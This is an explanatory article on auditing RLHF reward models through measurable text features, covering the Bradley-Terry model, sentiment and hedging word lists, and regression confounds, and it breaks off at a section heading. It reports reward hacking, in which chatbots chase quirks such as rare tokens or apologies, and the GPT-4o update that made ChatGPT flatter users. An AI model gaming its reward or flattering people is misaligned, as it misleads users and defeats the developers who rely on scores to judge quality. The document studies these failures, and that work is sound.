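# Auditing reward models with readable text features

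## What is a reward model, and what would an audit of one try to find out?

A reward model is a language model that scores the answers of other language models. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it to give higher numbers to answers people preferred, and companies then use its scores to train chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

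A reward model learns its scoring rules from many thousands of human choices and stores them in billions of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. An audit tries to find out which properties of an answer raise its score and whether anyone meant to reward them. One approach uses text features, which are properties anyone can measure from the text alone, such as the number of words or the share of hedging words like "perhaps".

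### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Each preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt and records which one a person, called the rater, chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. A user asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

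The pair records which answer the rater chose, but not why. GPT-4's answer gave the right name, Ramaphosa, but it was also far longer and more cautious. Any of these differences could have influenced the rater, and a reward model trained on the pair is exposed to all of them at once.

Developers need many pairs of answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

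The usual way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out, came from the study of contests between players. Let a and b be the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, and let exp(x) stand for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is then

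P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point and 88% if A leads by 2. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights until its scores fit the raters' known choices. For each pair of answers, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. To reduce the penalty, the program adjusts the weights to raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's.

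The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, a − b, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting any prediction. Suppose a poem scores 6 and an answer about tax law scores 2. Training never compared the two, so the 4-point gap doesn't show which is better. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores until human-written answers averaged zero. An auditor who collects high-scoring answers from many prompts and looks for what they share may therefore learn more about the prompts than about the answers. Comparing the scores of two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. The same applies to text features, so an audit uses the feature difference, which is a feature's value in one answer minus its value in the other.

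The formula also simplifies how people choose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are never circular, a single number can capture them, only the difference in scores affects the choice, and it doesn't matter which rater judged which pair. These assumptions often fail in practice. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and no set of scores can match both sides of a disagreement.

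### From scores to a chatbot

Once the reward model is trained, developers have a chatbot that already follows instructions answer a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training program changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To discourage large changes in the chatbot's behavior, the program also applies a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from their starting values, measured by the KL divergence. A setting called β controls the penalty's strength.

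Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the best possible solution to this tug-of-war. For each answer to a given prompt,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

If two answers were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 1 point, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but the arithmetic explains why even small scoring habits are worth auditing. A score difference too small to notice in any one comparison can lead the chatbot to give the higher-scoring kind of answer almost every time.

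A developer can also use a reward model without changing the chatbot's weights, by having the chatbot write several answers and showing the user only the top-scoring one. Another use is filtering training data by score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note both uses in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models.

All of these uses treat the score as a stand-in for quality, and optimising strongly for the score exposes its flaws. Liu and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation that drives a model toward answers that the reward model scores highly but that are not correspondingly good by the measure people care about. A reward model can be accurate on average over its training pairs and still make large errors on unusual answers. Because optimisation favours high scores even when they are wrong, it tends to produce the answers whose scores are most inflated, including kinds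 that were rare or absent in the training pairs.

The flaws can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Lambert mentions chatbots that repeat rare word fragments because a quirk of the reward model gives those fragments high scores. He also distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A chatbot that hacks its reward gets better at earning high scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score measures the wrong thing.

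### Choices, scores and behaviour

An audit can describe the choices raters make, the scores a reward model gives, or the behaviour of the chatbot trained on those scores. A finding about one is only indirect evidence about the others.

Raters' choices depend on who the raters are and what instructions they are given. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they don't claim that it represents human values in general. Raters also make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward an answer for its confidence even when it is wrong.

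A reward model's scores only partly match its raters' choices. When Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models predicted those raters' choices 72% of the time and the fifth group's choices 70% of the time. That is a good result given how often the raters disagreed with each other, but the models still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong. A reward model can also exaggerate a mild preference of its raters or learn a pattern that none of them cared about. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes the risk as one of shortcuts, which are features that correlate with human preference in a dataset without causing it.

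The reward model only partly determines the chatbot's behaviour, which also depends on the chatbot's starting point, the strength of the penalty and any other reward signals. Malik and colleagues found that using the reward model with the best benchmark result does not guarantee a good chatbot. Results can get significantly worse if the reward model comes from a different family of models than the chatbot.

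An episode at OpenAI shows how much the three can differ. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company started to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An audit of the clicks would probably have found a modest preference for agreeable answers, which OpenAI acknowledges user feedback can favour. Auditors could hardly have used that finding to predict how strongly the finished chatbot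 would flatter people.

### When a preference counts as a bias

Suppose an audit finds that a reward model gives longer answers higher scores. This preference isn't necessarily a fault, since longer answers may be better because they explain more or leave out less. In the South African example, the longer answer was also the correct one. A bias is a consistent preference that departs from some stated standard, so an auditor who calls a preference a bias has to say which standard applies.

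*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines a bias in a way that a computer can test. The test uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer meant to differ in only one feature. The reward model scores both versions, and an AI judge, a language model used in place of a human, picks the better one. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward on average but the judge picks the version with the feature less than half the time.

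They tried the test on Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. In one batch of prompts about politics, tripling the spaces between words raised the reward model's score by 0.41 points on average, but the judge preferred the spaced-out version only 3% of the time. For questions about made-up events, answers with invented details scored 2.52 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge chose those answers only 16% of the time. The reward model also scored lists higher when users asked for a how-to guide, though not across a broad mix of prompts. Lists suit how-to guides, so without a standard that counts against them, this finding shows only a preference.

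Whether an audit finds a bias can depend on the standard it compares the reward model against. Human choices are an imperfect standard, even though a reward model is meant to predict them. If raters fall for confident errors, a reward model that does the same will not count as biased. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes research in which RLHF made chatbots more persuasive and led human evaluators to accept incorrect answers more often. Wang and colleagues used an AI judge because it costs much less than a panel of people, but an AI judge may bring biases and overconfidence of its own.

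The remaining option is to judge bias against a stated policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. In the GPT-4o episode, the pull toward agreeable answers was a bias under the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but not when judged by the choices of users who tried the update before launch, since they seemed to like it. The policy did not help OpenAI catch the problem in time, because the company had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy.

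### Outside and inside audits

Audits also differ in what they examine. An outside audit uses only texts, labels and reward scores. Wang and colleagues ran one, which only required them to submit answers and read the scores. An inside audit reads or changes the reward model's weights or its internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way from the text to its output. In a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open language model, the activations at the last step before the score form a list, or vector, of 4,096 numbers. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Looking inside is useful because whatever affects the score has to pass through that vector, but the 4,096 numbers don't have names that explain what they represent. An outside audit in effect replaces them with a few named numbers, such as word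 count.

Researchers have two main tools for labelling activations. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a single property from them. For example, a researcher might collect answers already labelled as firm or hedged, record the activations for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new answers, the activations contain information about whether an answer is firm or hedged, but the reward model's score may not depend on that information.

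A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. People or an AI then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one on a reward model's activations, with 16,384 features, only 64 of them active at a time. One feature responded to content that promotes harmful or discriminatory themes. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so the model computes its score directly from the features.

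A sparse autoencoder can also work on embeddings, which are vectors that a separate text encoder produces to summarise a text. Verhoeven and colleagues point to work that trained autoencoders on the differences between the embeddings of two answers. Such an audit finds its features automatically, but it is still an outside audit because it never examines the reward model's internals. The features can be surprisingly specific. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of different chatbots, and one feature that distinguished them was a polite offer of further help, often in the closing line.

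Anyone who can obtain a reward model's scores can audit it from the outside, and simple text features are easy to interpret. But the model may respond to something that nobody thought to measure, or to a property such as factual accuracy that word counts barely capture.

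## How are length, emotional tone, certainty and agency measured in a text?

An outside audit needs numbers for properties that readers usually judge by feel, such as how warm or certain an answer sounds. Auditors get them by counting things in the text that tend to accompany the property, such as hedging words for uncertainty. A count is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Automated counts are very reliable, but Hunter and Grant point out in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective* that reliability can conflict with validity.

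### Length, formatting and readability

Length is the easiest feature to measure, though auditors have to choose a unit. Word counts are simple to interpret, but token counts are closer to what the reward model receives. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. Code and unusual names use more tokens than ordinary prose with the same number of words. To measure formatting, a program counts the symbols in the raw text that produce headings, bullet points and bold type.

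Readability formulas combine a few such counts. One of the best known, the Flesch-Kincaid formula, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "I think this will probably help you, but check with a doctor" has 12 words and 15 syllables, which gives it a grade of 3.8. Dropping "but" and splitting the sentence in two lowers the grade to 1.6, although the original was already easy to follow. The formula measures the length of words and sentences, and short ones often go along with easy reading but don't guarantee it. Bulleted lists in chatbot answers can also distort the grade, because a program that splits sentences only at full stops treats a list without any as one long sentence.

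### Word lists

Certainty and agency have no natural unit, so auditors often use word lists. A program counts the words in the text that match each category's list and divides by the total number of words. A typical list of hedges would match "think" and "probably" in the sentence about the doctor, which is two words in twelve, or 16.7%.

Even this small example involves choices about what to count. If the list contains the phrase "I think" and the program counts both of its words, the share rises to 25%. A separate list of boosters (words that make a claim firmer, such as "definitely" and "clearly") might include "will". The most cautious part of the sentence, the advice to check with a doctor, contains no hedging word.

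The best-known program of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). The psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues first developed it to analyse essays by people who had experienced trauma. The current version, LIWC-22, has over 100 built-in word lists. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words and 10 affiliation words, which would score 5.0% for positive emotion and 1.0% for affiliation. A word can belong to several categories, so the same few words can raise two scores together. For example, "celebrate" counts as both positive emotion and achievement.

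Researchers can also load their own word lists. Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) built one list for agency and one for communion in *The big two dictionaries*, following LIWC's approach. They found that the scores matched people's subjective ratings and related LIWC categories, but had little or no connection to unrelated categories. In job advertisements, the scores fit a familiar stereotype, with more agentic than communal words in advertisements for male-dominated jobs and the reverse for female-dominated jobs. The lists are public, and the software package liwca can download either a main or an alternate version, so an audit should state which it used.

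The Moral Foundations Dictionary sorts words by five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each concern has one list of words for upholding it and another for violating it. The scores show which moral vocabulary an answer uses, but not what position it takes. An answer explaining why a dictatorship demanded obedience could score high on authority without approving of that demand.

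### Lists for emotional tone

Sentiment lists give words a positive or negative value. They are an obvious tool for auditing reward models, since Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found that ten reward models scoring one-word answers about "the greatest thing ever" distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. Three lists are especially common:

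| List | Entries | Value of each word | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFINN | 2,477 | −5 to +5 | One researcher's judgement |
| BING | About 6,800 | Positive or negative | A small starting list, expanded through a database of synonyms |
| VADER | About 7,500 | −4 to +4 | The average of ten raters per entry |

*A new ANEW* (Nielsen, 2011) introduced AFINN for Twitter posts. Nielsen added up the values of a post's words, divided by the number of words, and compared the result with human ratings of 1,000 posts. The correlation was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A more elaborate program, SentiStrength, reached 0.61.

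BING, named after the computer scientist Bing Liu, and LIWC's emotion categories don't measure how strong a word is. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) point out in *VADER* that LIWC would score "The food here is exceptional" the same as "The food here is okay" because each sentence contains one positive word.

The sentiment tool VADER combines graded word values with five rules. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen the sentiment, words such as "extremely" and "marginally" raise or lower it, and negation reverses it. The fifth rule concerns "but", which usually introduces the part that matters more. In "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", "great" is worth 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5, so adding them gives a mildly positive 0.6. VADER halves the value before "but" and increases the value after it by half. The total becomes 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2, much closer to how a reader would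 take the complaint.

On about 4,200 tweets, VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the average of 20 human raters. Individual raters did about as well, at 0.89. However, Hutto and Gilbert developed VADER's rules by studying tweets, and a chatbot's answer is usually longer, more formal and less emotional. These results therefore don't establish that VADER would agree well with human raters on a chatbot's answers, such as advice about tax law.

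### Where counts go wrong

Without a rule for negation, a word list counts "not good" as positive. People often criticise by negating a positive word. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) gives examples from reviews of scientific papers, such as "not clear" and "not convinced". If a chatbot criticised a user's essay this way, an audit for flattery could mistake the criticism for praise. Certainty scores have the same weakness, since "I'm not certain" contains the word "certain".

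Simple rules only partly account for negation. If "not" reverses a word's value, "not great" scores −3.1 on VADER's scale, lower than "horrible". *Lex2Sent* (2022) instead multiplies a negated word's value by −0.5 when using AFINN, BING and two other word lists. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) examined two common rules, reversing the value and shifting it by a fixed amount, and found neither accurate. It also found that "will not" and "cannot" changed the sentiment more than negations built on "could", "would" or "may".

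A program also has to find the negation. VADER checks the three words before each sentiment word, which Hutto and Gilbert say catches nearly 90% of cases. It handles "not good" but misses "I don't think this plan is good", where "don't" comes five words earlier.

Words with several meanings cause other errors. LIWC counts "mad" as an anger word, even in "he's mad for her". Nielsen left words such as "patient", "firm" and "mean" out of AFINN because they are ambiguous. Hedge lists have the same problem with "about", which is a hedge in "about 40 people" but not in "a book about bees". LIWC's developers argue that such errors seldom matter, because a happy writer will usually use several positive words and few angry ones. That is plausible for a diary, but less so for a technical answer that repeats one misleading word. For example, an answer about how to "kill" a frozen program could score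 as violent.

*Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) reviewed 43 papers that applied LIWC to software engineering. Specialised vocabulary was a recurring concern, but 26 of the papers never formally evaluated whether LIWC worked on their texts.

Percentages are also unstable in short texts. Suppose an average of 2% of a chatbot's words are hedges, and each word is an independent draw. About 36% of its 50-word answers would then contain no hedges and score 0%, while one hedge would give 2% and two would give 4%. In 500-word answers, the score would usually fall between 1.4% and 2.6%. LIWC's guidance is to be sceptical of any text with fewer than 25 to 50 words.

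Measurements are more stable in longer texts, but length can still distort the comparison. Suppose a 50-word answer and a 400-word answer end with the same warning, which contains their only two hedges. Hedges make up 4% of the shorter answer and 0.5% of the longer one, so a reward model that only rewards length would appear to penalize hedging. With raw counts, the same model could appear to reward hedging, because longer answers have room for more hedges.

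VADER's overall score can become more extreme as a text gets longer, even if the proportion of positive words stays the same. The software adds up the word values to get a total, s, and converts it to a number between −1 and 1 using s / √(s² + 15). A sentence whose only sentiment word is "good" scores 0.44, while ten such sentences together score 0.98. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) notes that measures of vocabulary variety can also shift with length. A long text has to reuse common words, so the share of distinct words tends to fall.

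### Classifiers and language models as annotators

A trained classifier can take more context into account. Researchers collect texts that people have labelled, for example as polite or impolite, and a program learns which patterns distinguish the two groups. Its main weakness is that it may rely on patterns peculiar to its training texts. When Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on tweets, film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces, it matched or beat the trained classifiers on three of the four, even though those classifiers had learned from the same kind of text. Modern classifiers are far more capable than those of 2014 but no easier to inspect.

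A language model can rate features such as certainty without new labelled examples. An auditor asks it to rate how firmly an answer states its claims, say from 1 to 7. A good model will recognise "check with a doctor" as caution and "I don't think this plan is good" as criticism. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* that language models can take account of context, negation and the structure of a whole text, but that their ratings depend on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model, and raise problems of privacy and reproducibility.

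Anyone who doubts the 16.7% hedging score can check the two words that produced it, but a model's rating of 3 out of 7 can't be checked this way. The model can explain its rating, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that number. It may also be impossible to repeat the measurement if the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. Dima and colleagues studied five OpenAI models, and four of them were no longer available by January 2024.

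The annotator and the reward model are both language models, so they may share biases. If the annotator rates long, neatly formatted answers as more certain and the reward model scores them higher, the certainty ratings will correlate with the reward even if certainty itself has no effect.

People can rate properties that programs measure poorly. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, computed features such as sentiment automatically, but recruited 1,300 crowdworkers to judge whether personal profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. Two or three people rated each of about 7,000 profiles. This is affordable for one study but would be slow and expensive for an audit of several hundred thousand answers.

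### Scores with misleading names

LIWC-22 also produces four summary scores, called Analytic, Clout, Authentic and Tone. Each combines several word categories and runs from 1 to 99. Tone combines positive and negative language, and a score below 50 indicates a more negative text. Analytic came from a study of 50,000 college admission essays and rises with the use of articles and prepositions. Authentic came from research on lying, but in LIWC it is now described mainly as a measure of how little people monitor themselves as they speak or write.

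The formulas for LIWC's summary scores, including Clout, are proprietary. According to LIWC's documentation, users can compute the scores from the original research articles. Sajadi and colleagues disagree and call them LIWC's only non-transparent measures because their exact calculations are unknown. An auditor who finds that Clout predicts reward will therefore struggle to identify exactly which words are responsible.

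It's also unclear what the scores mean for a chatbot, which has no social rank to reveal. Dima and colleagues applied them to text from language models to detect when a provider has replaced one model with another, which only requires the scores to differ between models. But to show that a reward model favours confidence, an auditor needs a score that measures confidence.

LIWC's Clout score, which is meant to reflect status, confidence or leadership, grew out of studies in which higher-status people said "I" less often and "we" and "you" more often. It can therefore be misleading as a measure of certainty. A firm statement such as "I am absolutely certain that I am right" has low-Clout pronouns, while the pronouns in a tentative one such as "Maybe we could look at your options together" point toward high Clout. Chatbots often address the user as "you", so a difference in Clout between two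 answers may largely reflect how directly they address the user. LIWC's separate categories for tentative and certain words are a better starting point for measuring certainty, although they don't indicate whether a claim is true.

Agency scores can be misread in a similar way, because the agency list measures words about pursuing and achieving goals, no matter who is pursuing them. Advice on winning a promotion may be full of such words without presenting the chatbot as an agent. "I went ahead and cancelled your booking" describes the chatbot acting on its own initiative, but has few words about ambition or success. To measure how a chatbot presents itself, an auditor would have to look for statements in which "I" refers to the chatbot and the verb describes a decision, a wish or an action. These would be easier to label with a language model than with a word list.

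Emotional tone is also different from politeness. "I'm so sorry for your loss" is polite, but many sentiment lists count "sorry" and "loss" as negative words. "Great, now go away" is rude, but "great" is a strongly positive word. An audit showing that a reward model gives higher scores to positive tone therefore doesn't show that it gives higher scores to politeness.

### Do categories that predict also explain?

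Yeh and colleagues argue that when LIWC scores help predict an outcome, a separate test is needed before explaining that outcome by the names of the LIWC categories. They designed one using five collections of English and Chinese speech from 777 people, labelled for depression using questionnaires or diagnoses. Classifiers first predicted the labels from vectors that summarised each person's speech and, in some versions, the transcript. The researchers then added LIWC scores to see whether the predictions improved.

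They also replaced the real LIWC scores with three kinds of substitute. The first gave each person someone else's real scores. The second drew a random value for each category from the values found in the data. The third mixed all the categories mathematically, which kept nearly all the information but left no column that corresponded to a named category. If a substitute works as well as the real scores, an improvement can't be credited to the named categories in the person's own language.

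Adding the real LIWC scores hardly improved accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to people with and without the depression label. Adding the real scores changed macro-F1 by +0.002 in one main version of the experiment and −0.008 in the other. Macro-F1 was 0.008 higher with the real scores than with other people's scores in the first version, and 0.001 lower in the second. None of the main comparisons was statistically significant.

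The study was too small to rule out a real effect. With only five collections, the test Yeh and colleagues used could not produce a p-value below 0.0625, so no result could have met the usual 0.05 threshold. When they ran the same procedure on sentence embeddings instead of LIWC scores, replacing each person's data with someone else's lowered macro-F1 by 0.082. This suggests the procedure can show larger effects when they exist, although that result wasn't statistically significant either. LIWC may also have worked less well because some texts were short. In one Chinese collection, the median transcript had only 68 tokens, and on average 43% of a person's LIWC categories were zero.

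Yeh and colleagues still consider LIWC useful for describing how groups of people talk. It can likewise describe the answers a reward model scores highly, but that description doesn't establish which features the model responds to. For example, an auditor might find that highly rewarded answers contain more achievement words, but those answers may also be longer, more practical or better organised, and any of these differences could explain their scores.

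### Checks to run before an audit

An auditor should first compare each feature score with human judgement on the kind of text the audit will cover. For certainty, this means asking several people to rate how firmly each answer in a sample states its claims, without showing them the automated scores. If the raters disagree widely, there is no stable judgement to compare the score with. If they mostly agree, their average becomes the standard, and the agreement between one rater and that average shows how closely a score could reasonably be expected to match it. Since an audit works with feature differences, it also helps to show people both answers in a pair and ask which sounds more certain. This tests whether the score can separate two answers to the same medical question, for example, which it may fail to do even if it can separate legal disclaimers from advertising slogans.

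The next check is to edit a text to make it more certain and see whether its score rises. Hutto and Gilbert did something similar for sentiment when they wrote six to ten variations of each of 30 tweets and had 30 people rate them. Writing the sentiment words in capitals raised the perceived intensity by 0.73 points on average, and replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark raised it by 0.29. They built these averages into VADER's rules.

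Existing datasets can supply texts edited to differ in certainty. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *EVALUESTEER* to test whether reward models can adapt to a user's preferences. They used GPT-4o to write answers and rewrite them in 16 styles, which combined high or low levels of confidence, warmth, reading difficulty and length. People who checked a portion of the data judged 98.6% of it valid, with 95.5% agreement. An auditor could run a certainty score on these texts and count how often the high-confidence version scores higher. The result might overstate how well the score works, because the researchers kept only conversations in which another model, GPT-4.1, could reliably pick the answer with the requested style and values, and subtler differences would be harder to detect.

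A good certainty score should also stay the same when only other features change, and an edit meant to change certainty should change nothing else. Deleting the hedges from the sentence about the doctor gives "This will help you, but check with a doctor". That lowers the hedging share from 16.7% to zero, but it also shortens the sentence by a quarter and removes "I", which could raise the Clout score. "I know this will definitely help you, but check with a doctor" is a cleaner edit because it removes both hedges while keeping the twelve words and the pronouns.

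## How does a regression connect text features with reward scores?

Once an auditor has reliable feature scores, a regression can estimate how they relate to the reward. A regression is a formula, fitted to data, that predicts one quantity from several others. Here it predicts the difference between two answers' rewards from the differences in their feature scores. Because the formula includes several features, it can estimate how the reward differs between a firm answer and a hedged answer of the same length.

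### The procedure

The auditor first collects at least two answers to each of many prompts, often from an existing set of preference pairs. The reward model scores every answer, and a program computes the features.

The auditor then takes the differences in scores and features between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores would otherwise affect the regression. With more than two answers per prompt, the auditor can instead subtract the prompt's averages from each answer's score and features. Nine answers form 36 pairs but give only eight independent differences, so treating all 36 as separate evidence would make the results look too precise.

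Word counts and hedging percentages have different units. To make them comparable, the auditor usually divides each feature difference by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the differences spread. The formula to fit is then

reward gap = β₁ × (difference in feature 1) + β₂ × (difference in feature 2) + … + error

The fitting program finds the coefficients, β₁, β₂ and so on, that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The formula has no constant term because swapping the two answers should only reverse the sign of the gap.

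Suppose the coefficient for length is 0.75 and the standard deviation of the length differences is 150 words. If one answer is 150 words longer than the other and their other features are equal, the formula predicts that it will score 0.75 points higher, or 0.5 points per 100 words. Converting back to words is useful because a standardised coefficient depends on the spread of the sample. With the same reward model and a sample whose standard deviation is 300 words, the coefficient would be 1.5.

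To study choices instead of scores, auditors use a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γ₁ × difference in feature 1 + γ₂ × difference in feature 2 + …)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of feature differences in place of the reward gap. If γ₁ is 0.2, a difference of one standard deviation in the corresponding feature multiplies the odds by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, which turns a 50% chance into 55%. An auditor who fits the formula to raters' choices gets a description of the raters' preferences. The auditor can also fit it to the reward model's rankings, but that discards the size of each reward gap.

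Testing many features produces false alarms. If 19 independent features have no relationship with the reward, there is a 62% chance that at least one will pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0026 here. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Neither correction filters out effects that are real but trivial, and with 100,000 pairs even a tiny coefficient can be significant.

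The last step is to test the formula on prompts that weren't used to fit it. All the answers to a prompt therefore have to go in the same set, either the one for fitting or the one for testing.

### A hidden third factor

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points per 100 words and subtracts 0.1 for hedging, and that hedged answers are 80 words shorter on average. Hedged answers then score 0.5 points lower on average, 0.4 because they are shorter and 0.1 because they hedge. An auditor who compared only the averages would conclude that the penalty for hedging is 0.5 points, five times its actual size.

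Adding length to the regression fixes this. The formula now estimates the effect of hedging among answers of equal length, and the hedging coefficient comes out at −0.1. The two estimates are related by a simple rule:

coefficient without length = coefficient with length + (reward per word × difference in words)

In the example, the coefficient on hedging when length is left out of the regression is −0.1 + 0.005 × (−80) = −0.5. If hedged answers were instead 80 words longer, it would be +0.3, and hedging would appear to raise the reward.

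The correction works only if the sample contains hedged and firm answers of similar length. If every hedged answer had fewer than 100 words and every firm one had more than 200, the regression would have to extrapolate the relationship between length and reward across the gap.

The coefficients also depend on whether the regression captures the shape of the relationship between a feature and the reward. Scores might rise with length up to about 300 words and then level off. A straight line would overestimate the scores of very long answers, and any feature common in those answers, such as a closing disclaimer, could get a negative coefficient because of the line's poor fit. For each answer length, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a line mainly to answers of similar length, then joins the results into a curve. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes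 that earlier corrections often assumed the relationship was linear or didn't specify its shape, and trains a small model to learn the curve.

Another common hidden factor is which chatbot wrote the answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed votes on a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. In a regression that ignored which chatbots wrote the answers, an increase of one standard deviation in average sentence length went with 23.7% higher odds of winning. After the researchers accounted for the chatbots' identities, the figure fell to 2.3% and was no longer statistically significant, so most of the apparent preference for long sentences came from differences between chatbots.

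Controlling for a feature can also remove something the auditor wanted to measure. Zilinskas and colleagues note that a longer answer may be more complete, so holding length fixed can hide some real differences in quality. Hedging raises a related problem because it adds words. Suppose a chatbot adds a 20-word caveat to an otherwise unchanged answer. In the example above, the extra words raise the reward by 0.1 points and the hedging lowers it by 0.1, so the reward stays the same. The coefficient of −0.1 is still correct, but it measures the effect of replacing 20 other words with a caveat.

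A regression cannot adjust for a feature that nobody measured. If hedged answers are also less accurate, and the auditor has no measure of accuracy, the hedging coefficient will include part of the penalty for errors. Rewriting an answer to change only its hedging is a more direct test of how hedging affects the reward.

### Overlapping features

Headings, lists and bold type tend to appear in the same answers, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. When Zilinskas and colleagues tested headings without the other formatting features, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning. When they included bold type, lists, emoji and code blocks in the same regression, the figure fell to 9.1%. The estimate for lists fell from 16.8% to 6.6%. When a feature is tested alone, its estimate includes the effects of other features that usually appear with it.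 The joint estimates would also change if the auditor added or removed a feature, so they are not the features' true individual effects either.

Two measures of nearly the same property can even have coefficients with opposite signs. In a larger regression, the researchers measured vocabulary variety both as the share of distinct words in the whole answer and as the average share within a moving window of 50 words. The odds of winning fell by 26.3% for each standard deviation increase in the first measure and rose by 16.8% for each standard deviation increase in the second. The whole-answer measure falls as answers get longer, so its coefficient also reflected length. An auditor who had included only that measure might have reported that users dislike a varied vocabulary.

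The variance inflation factor (VIF) shows how serious the overlap is. To calculate it for headings, the auditor uses all the other features to predict headings and finds the share of the variation in headings that they account for. If that share is R², then

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A feature unrelated to the others has a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 1. If the others account for 80% of its variation, the VIF is 5, and the uncertainty around its coefficient is about 2.2 times (√5) as large as it would be without the overlap. A common rule is to drop features with a VIF above 5.

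Dropping a feature makes the remaining estimates more stable, but it also changes what they mean. If an auditor removes lists and keeps headings, the coefficient for headings will include much of what lists contributed. When features nearly always occur together, it's often better to combine them into one measure of formatting and accept that the data can't separate their effects.

### How much do the features explain?

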